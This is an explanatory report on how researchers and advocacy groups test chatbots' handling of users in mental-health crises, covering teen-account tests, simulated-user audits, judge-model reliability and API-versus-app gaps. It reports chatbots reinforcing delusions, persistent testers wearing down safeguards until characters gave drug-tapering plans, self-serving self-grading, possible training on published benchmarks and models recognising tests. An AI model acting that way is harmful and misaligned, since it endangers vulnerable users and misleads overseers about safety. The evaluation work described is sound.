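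Both statements can be true. Common Sense Media confirmed that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but did not publish how many fell into each group. Accounts still in the waiting period can't show whether OpenAI can detect a crisis, so the useful sample may be "several" accounts rather than "more than a dozen". A table showing when each account was linked, when the first disclosure came and when the testers stopped watching would settle much of the dispute. The delay is also a finding, because a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening may have no protection that night. OpenAI's help page did not mention the wait until the test drew attention to it.

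Common Sense Media's evidence does not establish its conclusion that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one disclosure. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer, and they had made hundreds of disclosures that OpenAI's systems could have caught. One of the post-launch alerts came on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so unless the account was already in use, it had only days of history. A better test would link a set of accounts a week ahead, use half only for homework and half for conversations about distress, and then send the same explicit disclosure from all of them. Until someone does this, the group's warning about teenagers who disclose a crisis after months of homework chats remains a guess.

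Common Sense Media's funding is another reason to want the raw records. ABC News notes that the group receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The money could encourage lenient findings, though a campaign group also gets attention for harsh ones. Neither incentive shows that the results are wrong.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

The same 201 prompts, sent before and after the launch from accounts registered as age 13, gave a before-and-after comparison of crisis referrals. Common Sense Media reports how often the replies named a crisis hotline:

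| Topic of the prompt | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on a broader measure that also counts medical resources and named professionals. On that measure, the share of replies with a referral fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, a difference of about six replies, so ChatGPT was missing referrals almost as often before the launch. After the launch, it encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94 per cent of replies, up from 87 per cent, but asked a question in only 13 per cent. It had previously asked questions in almost all replies, mostly to check whether the user was safe.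 ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts for which the clinicians thought none was needed.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 over the same period. This is compatible with the test result, because the total can rise when more teenagers use the product, or when hotlines appear where nobody needs them, even if the rate on prompts that warrant a hotline falls. Comparing the two results would require OpenAI to publish how many conversations should have included a hotline.

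The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the teen protections. The two rounds ran one after the other, and OpenAI changed the default model for paying users in August, so the new model may account for part of the difference. The group also did not calculate how often its graders agreed. This omission matters more for judgements of quality than for whether a reply named a hotline.

### From dangerous instructions to missed warning signs

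The test that drew wide attention to this method addressed a cruder question, whether ChatGPT would give a child dangerous information. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate created three 13-year-old personas, for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, each with 20 set prompts. Vilcarino (2025) reports that the 60 prompts produced 1,200 responses, more than half of them harmful. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* puts the figure for the self-harm persona at 44 per cent.

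The follow-up shows how easily such percentages are reported without details of the tests behind them. Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to the same questions 53 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent. But the original headline figure was already above half, so the 43 per cent must come from a different run or a different set of prompts. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-5 was worse.

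By October 2026, Common Sense Media had found that ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The prompts and scoring differed too much from those of the 2025 test to measure the improvement. Still, testers now mostly report different failures, in which the chatbot does not detect that someone needs help, or detects it but later responds as if it had not.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had already described this pattern. Testers working with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions, using both single messages and long conversations. All four generally gave crisis resources when a message stated suicidal intent outright, but they did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually. Gemini responded enthusiastically to a tester who described signs of psychosis,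 and Meta AI stopped expressing concern about an eating disorder when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, though it had no teen protections to test because Anthropic does not allow users under 18. The companies have since replaced the models involved, so the ranking is out of date.

The clearest evidence of how long a conversation must be before a safeguard fails comes from a test of Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), published by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, describes conversations with four popular therapist characters and one psychiatrist character. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages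 with each character. The characters at first discouraged stopping the drug, but two of the five later gave plans for coming off it, and one of these also urged the user to disregard their doctor's advice.

A short test would have missed how the characters' responses changed. One therapist character urged medical guidance at the 68th message but gave its own plan at about the 97th. The psychiatrist character held out until about the 149th. The tester returned to the subject repeatedly and at one point thanked the character for helping them find the courage to stop. The results therefore show that a persistent user can wear down the safeguard, not that every long conversation will.

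The kind of chatbot also matters. Brewster and colleagues tested 25 popular chatbots, of which 10 were general assistants and 15 were companions, designed to meet a user's social needs or sustain a relationship. The investigator held 75 conversations, playing a teenager with each chatbot in three scenarios adapted from medical training cases on suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use.

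| Graders' verdict | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised the need for more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The published significance tests treat the 75 conversations as independent, although each chatbot contributed three. Counting each chatbot only once would still leave a gap, with about 8 of 10 general assistants replying appropriately compared with about 3 of 15 companions. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200.

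### Features that only an account can reveal

A language model's text can be tested in many ways, including automated ones, but some safeguards, such as parent alerts and age settings, exist only in the product. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as age 19, then wrote as middle-school pupils. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

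According to Fried, OpenAI replied that age prediction relies on several signals, not just a stated age, and can take up to two weeks. The company says it applies some weaker protections in the meantime. The test ended too early to show whether the accounts would ever switch, but it did show that a child who gives a false age can spend at least a week without the full protections, even after telling the chatbot their real age.

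Crisis banners also depend on the product, so a grader who sees only the model's text can fail to notice that a banner appeared, or that one was missing when it should have appeared. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of OpenAI's health service that ran each scenario in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance. Crisis alerts appeared in some lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. Like the paired tests used in housing, this design can show which detail changed the outcome.

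Testing a chatbot's memory requires an account with earlier conversations. One of Common Sense Media's testers described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget. It replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. Only OpenAI knows whether its separate safety systems kept a warning. The app also showed testers requests for feedback on a new version of ChatGPT in the middle of a conversation about psychosis, and for an App Store rating an hour into one about disordered eating. A test of the model alone would not have found either interruption.

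### How far the results can be taken

A documented failure proves that the product can fail in that way, but a success does not prove that the next attempt will go well. Testers also hold too few conversations to estimate rates precisely. Even if none of 13 eligible accounts produced an alert, the true alert rate could still be about 20 per cent.

The script also limits what the results can show. Testers choose the illness, the pace and how hard to push, and an adult's idea of how a distressed 13-year-old writes may be wrong. These choices can make a chatbot look safer or less safe than it is. Explicit disclosures are easier to detect than the hints many teenagers give, so a chatbot that passes may still miss distress in real users. A tester who keeps rewording a refused request may find failures that few real users would reach.

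Published exchanges are also unrepresentative, because groups that want companies to change print the worst ones and newspapers repeat the worst of those. Common Sense Media's clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT for Teens told users in crisis to be sound, but the group still gave the product its lowest possible rating. Under the group's stated rule, severe harm at a meaningful frequency decides the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere. The rule is defensible for a product used by millions of children, but it means the rating doesn't measure the chatbot's average behavior. Publishing the full transcripts, or a random sample of them, would let readers see the ordinary replies as well.

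How often real users meet these failures remains unknown. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School asks whether the average teenager is at risk or the upsetting examples are "extreme exceptions". Ryan Brewster, who led the comparison of 25 chatbots, cautions in the same article that their overall quality is hard to judge because the study did not compare them with clinicians. That comparison matters because clinicians also fall short, as did the doctors who asked about suicide in only 36 per cent of visits. Without it, a test can show that a chatbot falls short of the ideal, but not whether it does worse than the help a person would otherwise get.

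### Legal and practical obstacles

Chatbot testers, unlike most mystery shoppers, often break a contract. OpenAI's terms of use require accurate registration details, so an adult who registers as a 13-year-old violates them. The terms also forbid users to bypass safety measures, and a tester who keeps probing a refusal may be violating that rule. OpenAI can close the account, which destroys the history that a test of alerts or memory depends on.

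Criminal liability is less likely in the United States than it once seemed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal court held that breaking a site's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), though it left open how far contract terms can limit authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager may not count as security research. A company could still sue a tester for breach of contract.

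Housing testers have a stronger legal position than chatbot testers. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about a vacancy could sue even though she never meant to rent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. This would remove much of the risk, but each company would write its own terms and could withdraw the promise, so testers whom a company wanted to stop would need a statute to protect them.

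Using real children would solve the problem of false ages, as it did for the Federal Trade Commission's shoppers, but no responsible researcher would ask a 13-year-old to act out a suicidal crisis for weeks. The testers have to be adults, which complicates any test of age prediction. OpenAI's system uses signals such as the age of the account and the hours of use. If it leaves an adult who is posing as a child in the adult version, it has classified the tester correctly.

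Tests can also take up the time of people who handle real emergencies. A convincing persona may join the same queue for OpenAI's human reviewers as a child in danger. Testers can limit the harm by controlling the parent account, running only as many crisis conversations as the question requires, and never calling or texting the hotline a chatbot offers. Some products react faster than ChatGPT. Common Sense Media reports that mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. A tester has to be ready to answer that call, and testers should try a product that might send police or an ambulance only by arrangement with the company.

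## Simulated users and automated grading

A human tester may need weeks to hold a few hundred conversations. Researchers can run tens of thousands by using a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given condition and goal. A judge model then grades the chatbot's replies. This lets researchers test dozens of chatbots with the same persona, several times each. But the results also depend on the simulated user and the judge, and either model can make mistakes.

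Earlier automated tests sent chatbots fixed questions. In a RAND study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of each. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which showed how much a chatbot's answer varied between attempts. ChatGPT and Claude answered the lowest-risk questions directly and never gave a direct answer to the highest-risk ones, but they were inconsistent on those in between. Like other one-message tests, the study could not show how a chatbot responds when a user pushes back.

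### One persona, step by step

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Nour and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system that audits chatbots using simulated users. Most of these users are mentally unwell, but a comparison group is healthy and has everyday problems, such as putting off a difficult email.

The researchers start with a short description of a persona who wants to hear that an email can wait. In it, they instruct the model playing the persona to stay in character, draw on a realistic background and never reveal its aim. They also explain that the test is meant to find out whether the chatbot keeps giving the person permission to delay or helps them get started.

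The model playing the user then writes an opening message, perhaps about an email to a landlord that has sat unsent since Monday. The chatbot replies, and the simulated user's next message depends on that reply. If the chatbot suggests drafting one sentence, for example, the user might say they are too tired. The conversation ends after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user marks the test complete.

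Next, the judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 13 dimensions. The most relevant is whether the chatbot encourages avoidance. A chatbot that sympathises and offers to help with the first line of the email should score near 1, while one that keeps agreeing that the email can wait should score higher. The judge also scores each exchange without the rest of the conversation as context.

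Finally, clinicians grade a sample of exchanges without knowing the chatbot, the persona or the judge's score. If their grades match the judge's, the researchers have some reason to trust the judge on the thousands of exchanges that no clinician reads. SIM-VAIL's clinicians saw only exchanges with the unwell personas, so they didn't check conversations like the one about the email.

### What SIM-VAIL found

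The team created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims: confirmation of a belief, permission for something risky, reassurance, closeness with the chatbot, agreement that nothing is wrong, or admiration for the symptoms. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The chatbots were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama from 2024 and 2025, which the team accessed through an API rather than the companies' apps.

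Two of the 13 dimensions are overall risk and therapeutic quality. The others cover specific failings:

- enabling self-harm
- flattery
- reinforcing distorted beliefs
- enabling risky actions
- feeding avoidance
- encouraging dependence
- playing down symptoms
- glamorising symptoms
- unsafe medical advice
- encouraging harm to others
- stigmatising the user

The judge model produced nearly all of what the University of Oxford describes as more than 90,000 "clinical ratings". Thirteen scores for each of 6,329 exchanges come to about 82,000, and the scores for whole conversations bring the total to nearly 93,000. Clinicians contributed about 490 ratings in the main validation study.

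The chatbots gave concerning replies to almost every type of user, though newer models generally did better. The February preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026), reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and Grok 4 the highest. Risk was greatest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots did worst when users wanted admiration for their symptoms or emotional closeness, and best when they wanted reassurance.

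In at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64 per cent), the judge gave one or more replies a risk score of 7 or higher. The simulated users were instructed to steer the conversations towards trouble, and the university warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

### How risk builds up

Risk scores tended to rise during a conversation, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The team calls this pattern a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop," in which a reply that would comfort many people reinforces a particular user's symptom. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a surface is contaminated and feels better when the chatbot says no. That relief makes them more likely to ask again, so the checking continues.

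A rising score alone doesn't prove that such a loop exists. The simulated user keeps pursuing its aim, so later messages may be harder to answer well. One peer reviewer pointed out that the data would also fit a chatbot that escalates regardless of what the user does. In response, Weilnhammer, Nour and colleagues went back to the first high-risk reply in each of the 518 conversations, excluded the two that involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran two experiments.

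In one experiment, the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new answer had a lower risk score, so the chatbot was reacting to what the user wrote. In the other experiment, they replaced the chatbot's risky reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. On a ten-point scale, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the unaltered conversation, and its fifth scored 0.42 points lower. One safer reply therefore had a lasting effect, but the effect was too small to make a harmful conversation safe.

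The experiments did not establish that the chatbot's replies make the user worse, which is the other half of the loop. The simulated users pushed only slightly less hard towards their aims after a safer reply, as might be expected of models instructed to keep pushing. The team acknowledges that a firm answer would need more realistic simulated users and validated measures of how they behave.

Ten exchanges is also a short conversation. When the team extended the conversations that had ended early to the full ten, the average risk score rose by only 0.23 points. This suggests that stopping early barely distorted the results, but the test did not cover people who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Risk also does not always increase as a conversation continues. 404 Media reported on a study of delusional users in which the safer chatbots became more cautious over time.

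### Transluce and the companies' data

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, which at least eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. The users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. On average, each user talked to each variant about four times, and a conversation had about 20 messages.

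Judge models checked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing about suicide when details suggest the user is writing about themselves.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of these deliberately difficult conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

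Many of the remaining failures occurred when the chatbot treated the user's situation as a practical task, and some models still helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that Transluce increasingly found help and harm in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge the user to seek support and still produce the text they asked for. This is an improvement over older models, which more often gave the harmful content without expressing concern, but a grader who only checks for a crisis referral will pass some harmful replies.

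A chatbot can refer more users to help than before and still refer too few. In October, Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

Transluce had information that few outsiders can get. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period (a week, according to an Axios newsletter) and gave Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Transluce used these to make its simulated users more like real ones. It has since published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, along with its transcripts, personas, rubrics and a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

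This arrangement protects users' privacy, but it relies on the companies to scan for distress. If their scans missed people who hint at distress without naming it, those people would be missing from the patterns too, and the simulated users' distress would be easier to recognise than real users' distress. The patterns also come from users of only two products, and people may write differently to Grok or Meta AI.

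None of the three developers that responded to Axios disputed the findings. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve. Google said Gemini "continues to improve". Their published statements did not address the finding about replies that combined help and harm. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that failures will always occur and that developers need to anticipate them.

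### Narrower tests, and one that starts from real conversations

Other tests are narrower or take the user's messages from other sources. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests only how chatbots handle suicide risk. Its simulated users vary in how much danger they are in and how openly they disclose it, and the judge follows a rubric written with clinicians. The narrow scope makes it easier to define a good reply precisely, but a chatbot could pass and still encourage a manic user to stop sleeping.

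The company mpathic worked with psychologists to build a benchmark that covers suicide and eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on suicide, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies, so here too the ranking depends on what the grader counts. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, said the quality of advice also tended to decline in long conversations.

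DelusionEval, from researchers at Stanford, uses real conversations instead of a simulated user. It gives each chatbot part of a conversation from someone who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and examines how the chatbot continues it. The test uses 589 conversation histories, averaging about 21 messages each. Using real messages avoids the question of whether the user's words are realistic, but the user can't react to the new reply, so the test can't follow the conversation any further. All the histories come from 18 people, and extra excerpts from the same person add less information than excerpts from new people would.

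| Test | Problems covered | Source of the user's messages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and depression | A model playing one of 30 profiles | 810 conversations, 9 chatbots |
| Transluce | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania | A model playing one of 157 users, informed by patterns in real chats | Over 50,000 conversations, 77 model variants |
| VERA-MH | Suicide risk | A model playing users at different levels of risk | Models from four providers |
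| DelusionEval | Delusions | Real transcripts | 589 histories from 18 people |

### Whether models write like people in crisis

SIM-VAIL offers the most detailed published evidence on how realistic simulated users are. Its clinicians rated the simulated messages 4.14 out of 5 for realism on average, and judged only 1 per cent clearly artificial. However, they knew that a language model had written every message, and they saw no real ones for comparison. A score of 4.14 would be excellent if real messages scored 4.2, but noticeably low if they scored 4.9. A stronger test would be to mix real and simulated messages and ask crisis-line staff to tell them apart.

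The clinicians also saw only one exchange at a time, so they could have found each message believable even if the conversation as a whole was not. A real person may change the subject, give up after one bad reply or come back a week later, whereas SIM-VAIL's simulated users pursue one aim for up to ten exchanges. The team also acknowledges that its profiles don't capture how culture, education, age or language affect how people express symptoms. Chatbots may do worse with people who write in ways the simulator rarely imitates, and the test would not detect this.

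How realistic simulated users need to be depends on the purpose of the test. A plausible user is enough to show that a chatbot can be led into praising a manic user's sleeplessness. The same goes for comparing two models, as long as the unrealistic parts don't favour one of them. Estimating how often real users receive such replies is much harder, because the mix of simulated conversations would also have to match real traffic.

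### Whether judges and clinicians agree

In the main check on SIM-VAIL's judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. Their risk scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at 0.41. The team concluded that the judge ranks replies at least as reliably as an individual doctor.

Beating that figure is easier than it sounds, because a doctor's score combines a judgement that doctors share with that doctor's own quirks. If the quirks are independent, a judge that captured the shared judgement perfectly would have this correlation with a single doctor:

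√0.41 ≈ 0.64

SIM-VAIL's judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 with the shared judgement (0.49 ÷ 0.64). This makes it useful but imperfect for ranking replies.

These correlations don't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient overall. Before calculating them, the team subtracted each doctor's average score, so a judge that marked every reply two points too low would have had the same correlations. Such a bias could affect any result that depends on a cut-off, such as the count of conversations with a reply scoring 7 or more. Of the 11 doctors who disclosed a specialty, nine were GPs or general doctors rather than mental health specialists.

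Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (coefficient 0.73). Weilnhammer had helped choose the 13 dimensions, so this result shows that the judge can apply the team's standard but doesn't show whether other psychiatrists would choose the same one.

Scores also depend on which model does the grading. When the team had four chatbots grade their own conversations, each gave itself a lower risk score than the other three gave it. The difference averaged 0.9 points, ranging from 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.76 for Grok 4. The team states that no chatbot graded itself in the SIM-VAIL analyses. This is true of the scores for whole conversations, which came from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the paper's peer review file names Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots under test, as the judge of individual exchanges. The ranking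 probably stands, because Sonnet 4.5 scored itself only slightly lower than the other chatbots did and the other judges' scores for whole conversations also favoured it, but a judge from outside the test group would have avoided the doubt.

Even a good judge can give misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of the replies that reinforce a delusion and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The earlier correction for detector errors would raise an observed rate of 36 per cent only to 39 per cent, but it would cut an observed 2 per cent almost in half, to 1.1 per cent. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between old and new models in Transluce's results, though they could easily change the ranking of the best models. To rank those, clinicians would need to check many more of the replies that the judge flagged, along with a random sample of those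 it passed.

### Whose clinical standard

A judge can agree perfectly with clinicians and still apply a standard that others reject. Three psychiatrists on the SIM-VAIL team chose its dimensions, Spring Health's staff developed the VERA-MH test, and Transluce consulted experts from bodies including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a public benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers emergencies as well as everyday stress, relationships and supporting someone else. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one clinician, but the organisation running the test still decides whom to invite and how to handle their disagreements.

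One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers questioned the grading standard. Therapists for psychosis often tell patients that unusual experiences are common, and they acknowledge the distress without endorsing the belief behind it. A crude grader could penalize this as minimizing symptoms. The reviewer also observed that most people would reassure a friend with obsessive-compulsive disorder, unaware that reassurance can prolong the problem, and asked whether a chatbot should have to do better.

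The team answered that it should, because a chatbot is an engineered product that is always available, reaches huge numbers of people and may sound authoritative. The team accepted that validation and reassurance can be therapeutic, and separated failures such as enabling self-harm from behaviour that does harm only in some contexts or through repetition. A single risk score blurs this distinction, because a chatbot that occasionally enables self-harm could have the same average as one that often gives too much reassurance.

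### After a test becomes public

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but developers can then train on it, by accident or on purpose. A fixed list of questions is the easiest to exploit, since a model can learn good answers to those questions without getting better at anything else.

Simulated users make a test somewhat harder to game because the conversation changes every time, but the personas and the rubric stay the same. A developer with both could generate millions of practice conversations and reward its model for high scores from the judge. This would make the chatbot safer if the rubric captures good care. But if the judge gives high scores too readily for a warm tone and a hotline number, the chatbot would learn to supply those. Transluce has published its personas and rubrics and plans to release its tools by the end of 2026, so other developers and researchers will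 be able to reuse the whole method.

Testers can guard against this by publishing some personas and keeping others secret. If a new model passed 95 per cent of conversations with the public personas but 80 per cent with secret ones of the same difficulty, the gap would suggest that it had learned the test. Testers need to replace the secret personas regularly, because the company running the model can record the test conversations.

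### Who runs and pays for the tests

The organisations behind these tests have their own interests. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* lists the SIM-VAIL team's affiliations as the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research, the University of Sydney's medical school, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and Microsoft AI. The senior author, Matthew Nour, listed Microsoft AI as an affiliation in the preprint. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and makes Copilot, which competes with the nine chatbots tested but was not among them. However, OpenAI's models did not perform best, and the team released its data and code, which one reviewer looked through and found sufficient to reproduce the analysis.

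The VERA-MH paper lists Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care, as an affiliation for all nine authors. The clinicians who checked the judge's ratings also came from Spring Health. The company could benefit if general-purpose chatbots looked unsafe next to professional services. Mpathic is also a business, and a well-known benchmark advertises its expertise. Both interests are reasons for clinicians from outside these companies to repeat the grading, though neither makes the results wrong.

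Transluce depends on developers in a different way. It needed their cooperation for usage patterns and special access, and a developer unhappy with one report could refuse to help with the next. Publishing the agreement template lets readers see what the companies could control. Funding can create a similar dependence. Anthropic's $5 million would pay for outside tests that may cover its own products. A funder that doesn't sell a chatbot could pay for the tests instead, but it could not supply the usage patterns.

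## Whether a test result holds for the product people use

A test with realistic personas and accurate graders can still produce results that don't hold for the product people use. The tester may have reached a different system from the one in the app, or the company may have changed the system since the test. The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. A few thousand short conversations can also miss a rare failure that affects many people, since some 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, by OpenAI's estimate.

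### The API and the app

Automated tests usually reach a model through the API, as the SIM-VAIL team did for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, while the public uses the chat interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Princeton University, compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, trying the same 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes. Five openings suggested mania or psychosis, five raised conspiracy theories, four began looser discussions on subjects such as AI consciousness, and none was about suicide.

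The language model Kimi K2 played the user. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied each message into the chat window by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances.

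| Average points per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's score for help referrals was 40 times as high in ChatGPT as through the API, and its harmful score was about two-fifths lower. GPT-5, by contrast, scored slightly higher for harm and lower for help in ChatGPT than through the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The harmful score fell by 85 per cent through the API, compared with 69 per cent in ChatGPT, and the API results included a huge rise in help referrals that did not occur in ChatGPT. Because the gap changed direction between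 models, no fixed correction can turn an API score into an app score.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because each column is based on 14 conversations. GPT-4o's API score for help referrals comes from a handful of referrals in 280 replies, so one or two more would change the 40-fold ratio a lot. The matching ChatGPT score has an error range of about 0.1 to 1.5. The GPT-5 differences are small enough to be due to chance.

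The two graders also agreed only moderately, with scores that correlated at 0.41 across all eight behaviours. They agreed much more on help referrals (0.68) than on harmful advice (0.09), so the grading of referrals is more reliable. Using GPT-5 as the judge instead did not change the main comparisons.

OpenAI told developers that the API version of GPT-5 used in this test pointed to the snapshot then running in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues list several things that could still differ, including further training, the system prompt, the available tools, the safety filters and the numerical precision of the model's weights. ChatGPT's router could also have passed a sensitive message to another model, and they found no indication that the API did the same. They could not tell which of these caused the gap.

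Company tests can differ from the product people use in similar ways. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to match most use, so the scores may not apply to people who choose a higher one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but the company ran its standard safety tests, including those on user wellbeing, on Mythos, which only vetted users can access. The public gets Fable, the same model with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards probably have little effect on how it responds to someone in distress.

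A company can also switch on the product's safeguards for a test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its under-18 tests with the teen protections on. In some tests with ambiguous self-harm conversations, it used a safeguard that combines warning signs from several chats.

### Changes under the same name

A silent update is an unannounced change to a deployed model, system prompt or safeguard. Outsiders notice one only if they repeat a test and get a different answer.

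Kirgis and colleagues repeated an earlier test of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their co-author Sam Paech had tested both models through the API in mid-August 2025 using SpiralBench, his public benchmark, from which they borrowed their opening messages. When they ran the API test again in early October, GPT-4o's scores had barely changed, but GPT-5's harmful score had gone from about ten times its helpful score to roughly a tenth of it. Because GPT-4o's scores were stable, a fault in the test set-up is an unlikely explanation. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because a judge model produced these scores. Human graders, who saw only the October conversations, put GPT-5's helpful score at 2.6 times its harmful score.

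One update that fits the timing is the new default model OpenAI released on 3 October, which scored much higher on psychosis and mania than the August version. The API name pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using, so the October conversations may have reached the new version. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the exact dates of their runs, so this is a likely cause but not an established one. Between the release and 27 October, when OpenAI published its evaluation, anyone who reported the August results would have been describing a model that ChatGPT no longer used, without official scores to show the difference.

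Announced updates also make it hard to tell from a model's name which version was tested. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and described changes to both in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a further Luna update dated 29 October. A test of "GPT-6 Luna" could therefore refer to any of three versions from a six-week period. OpenAI's own comparisons of a new model with an older one may also use a later version of the older model than the one it launched.

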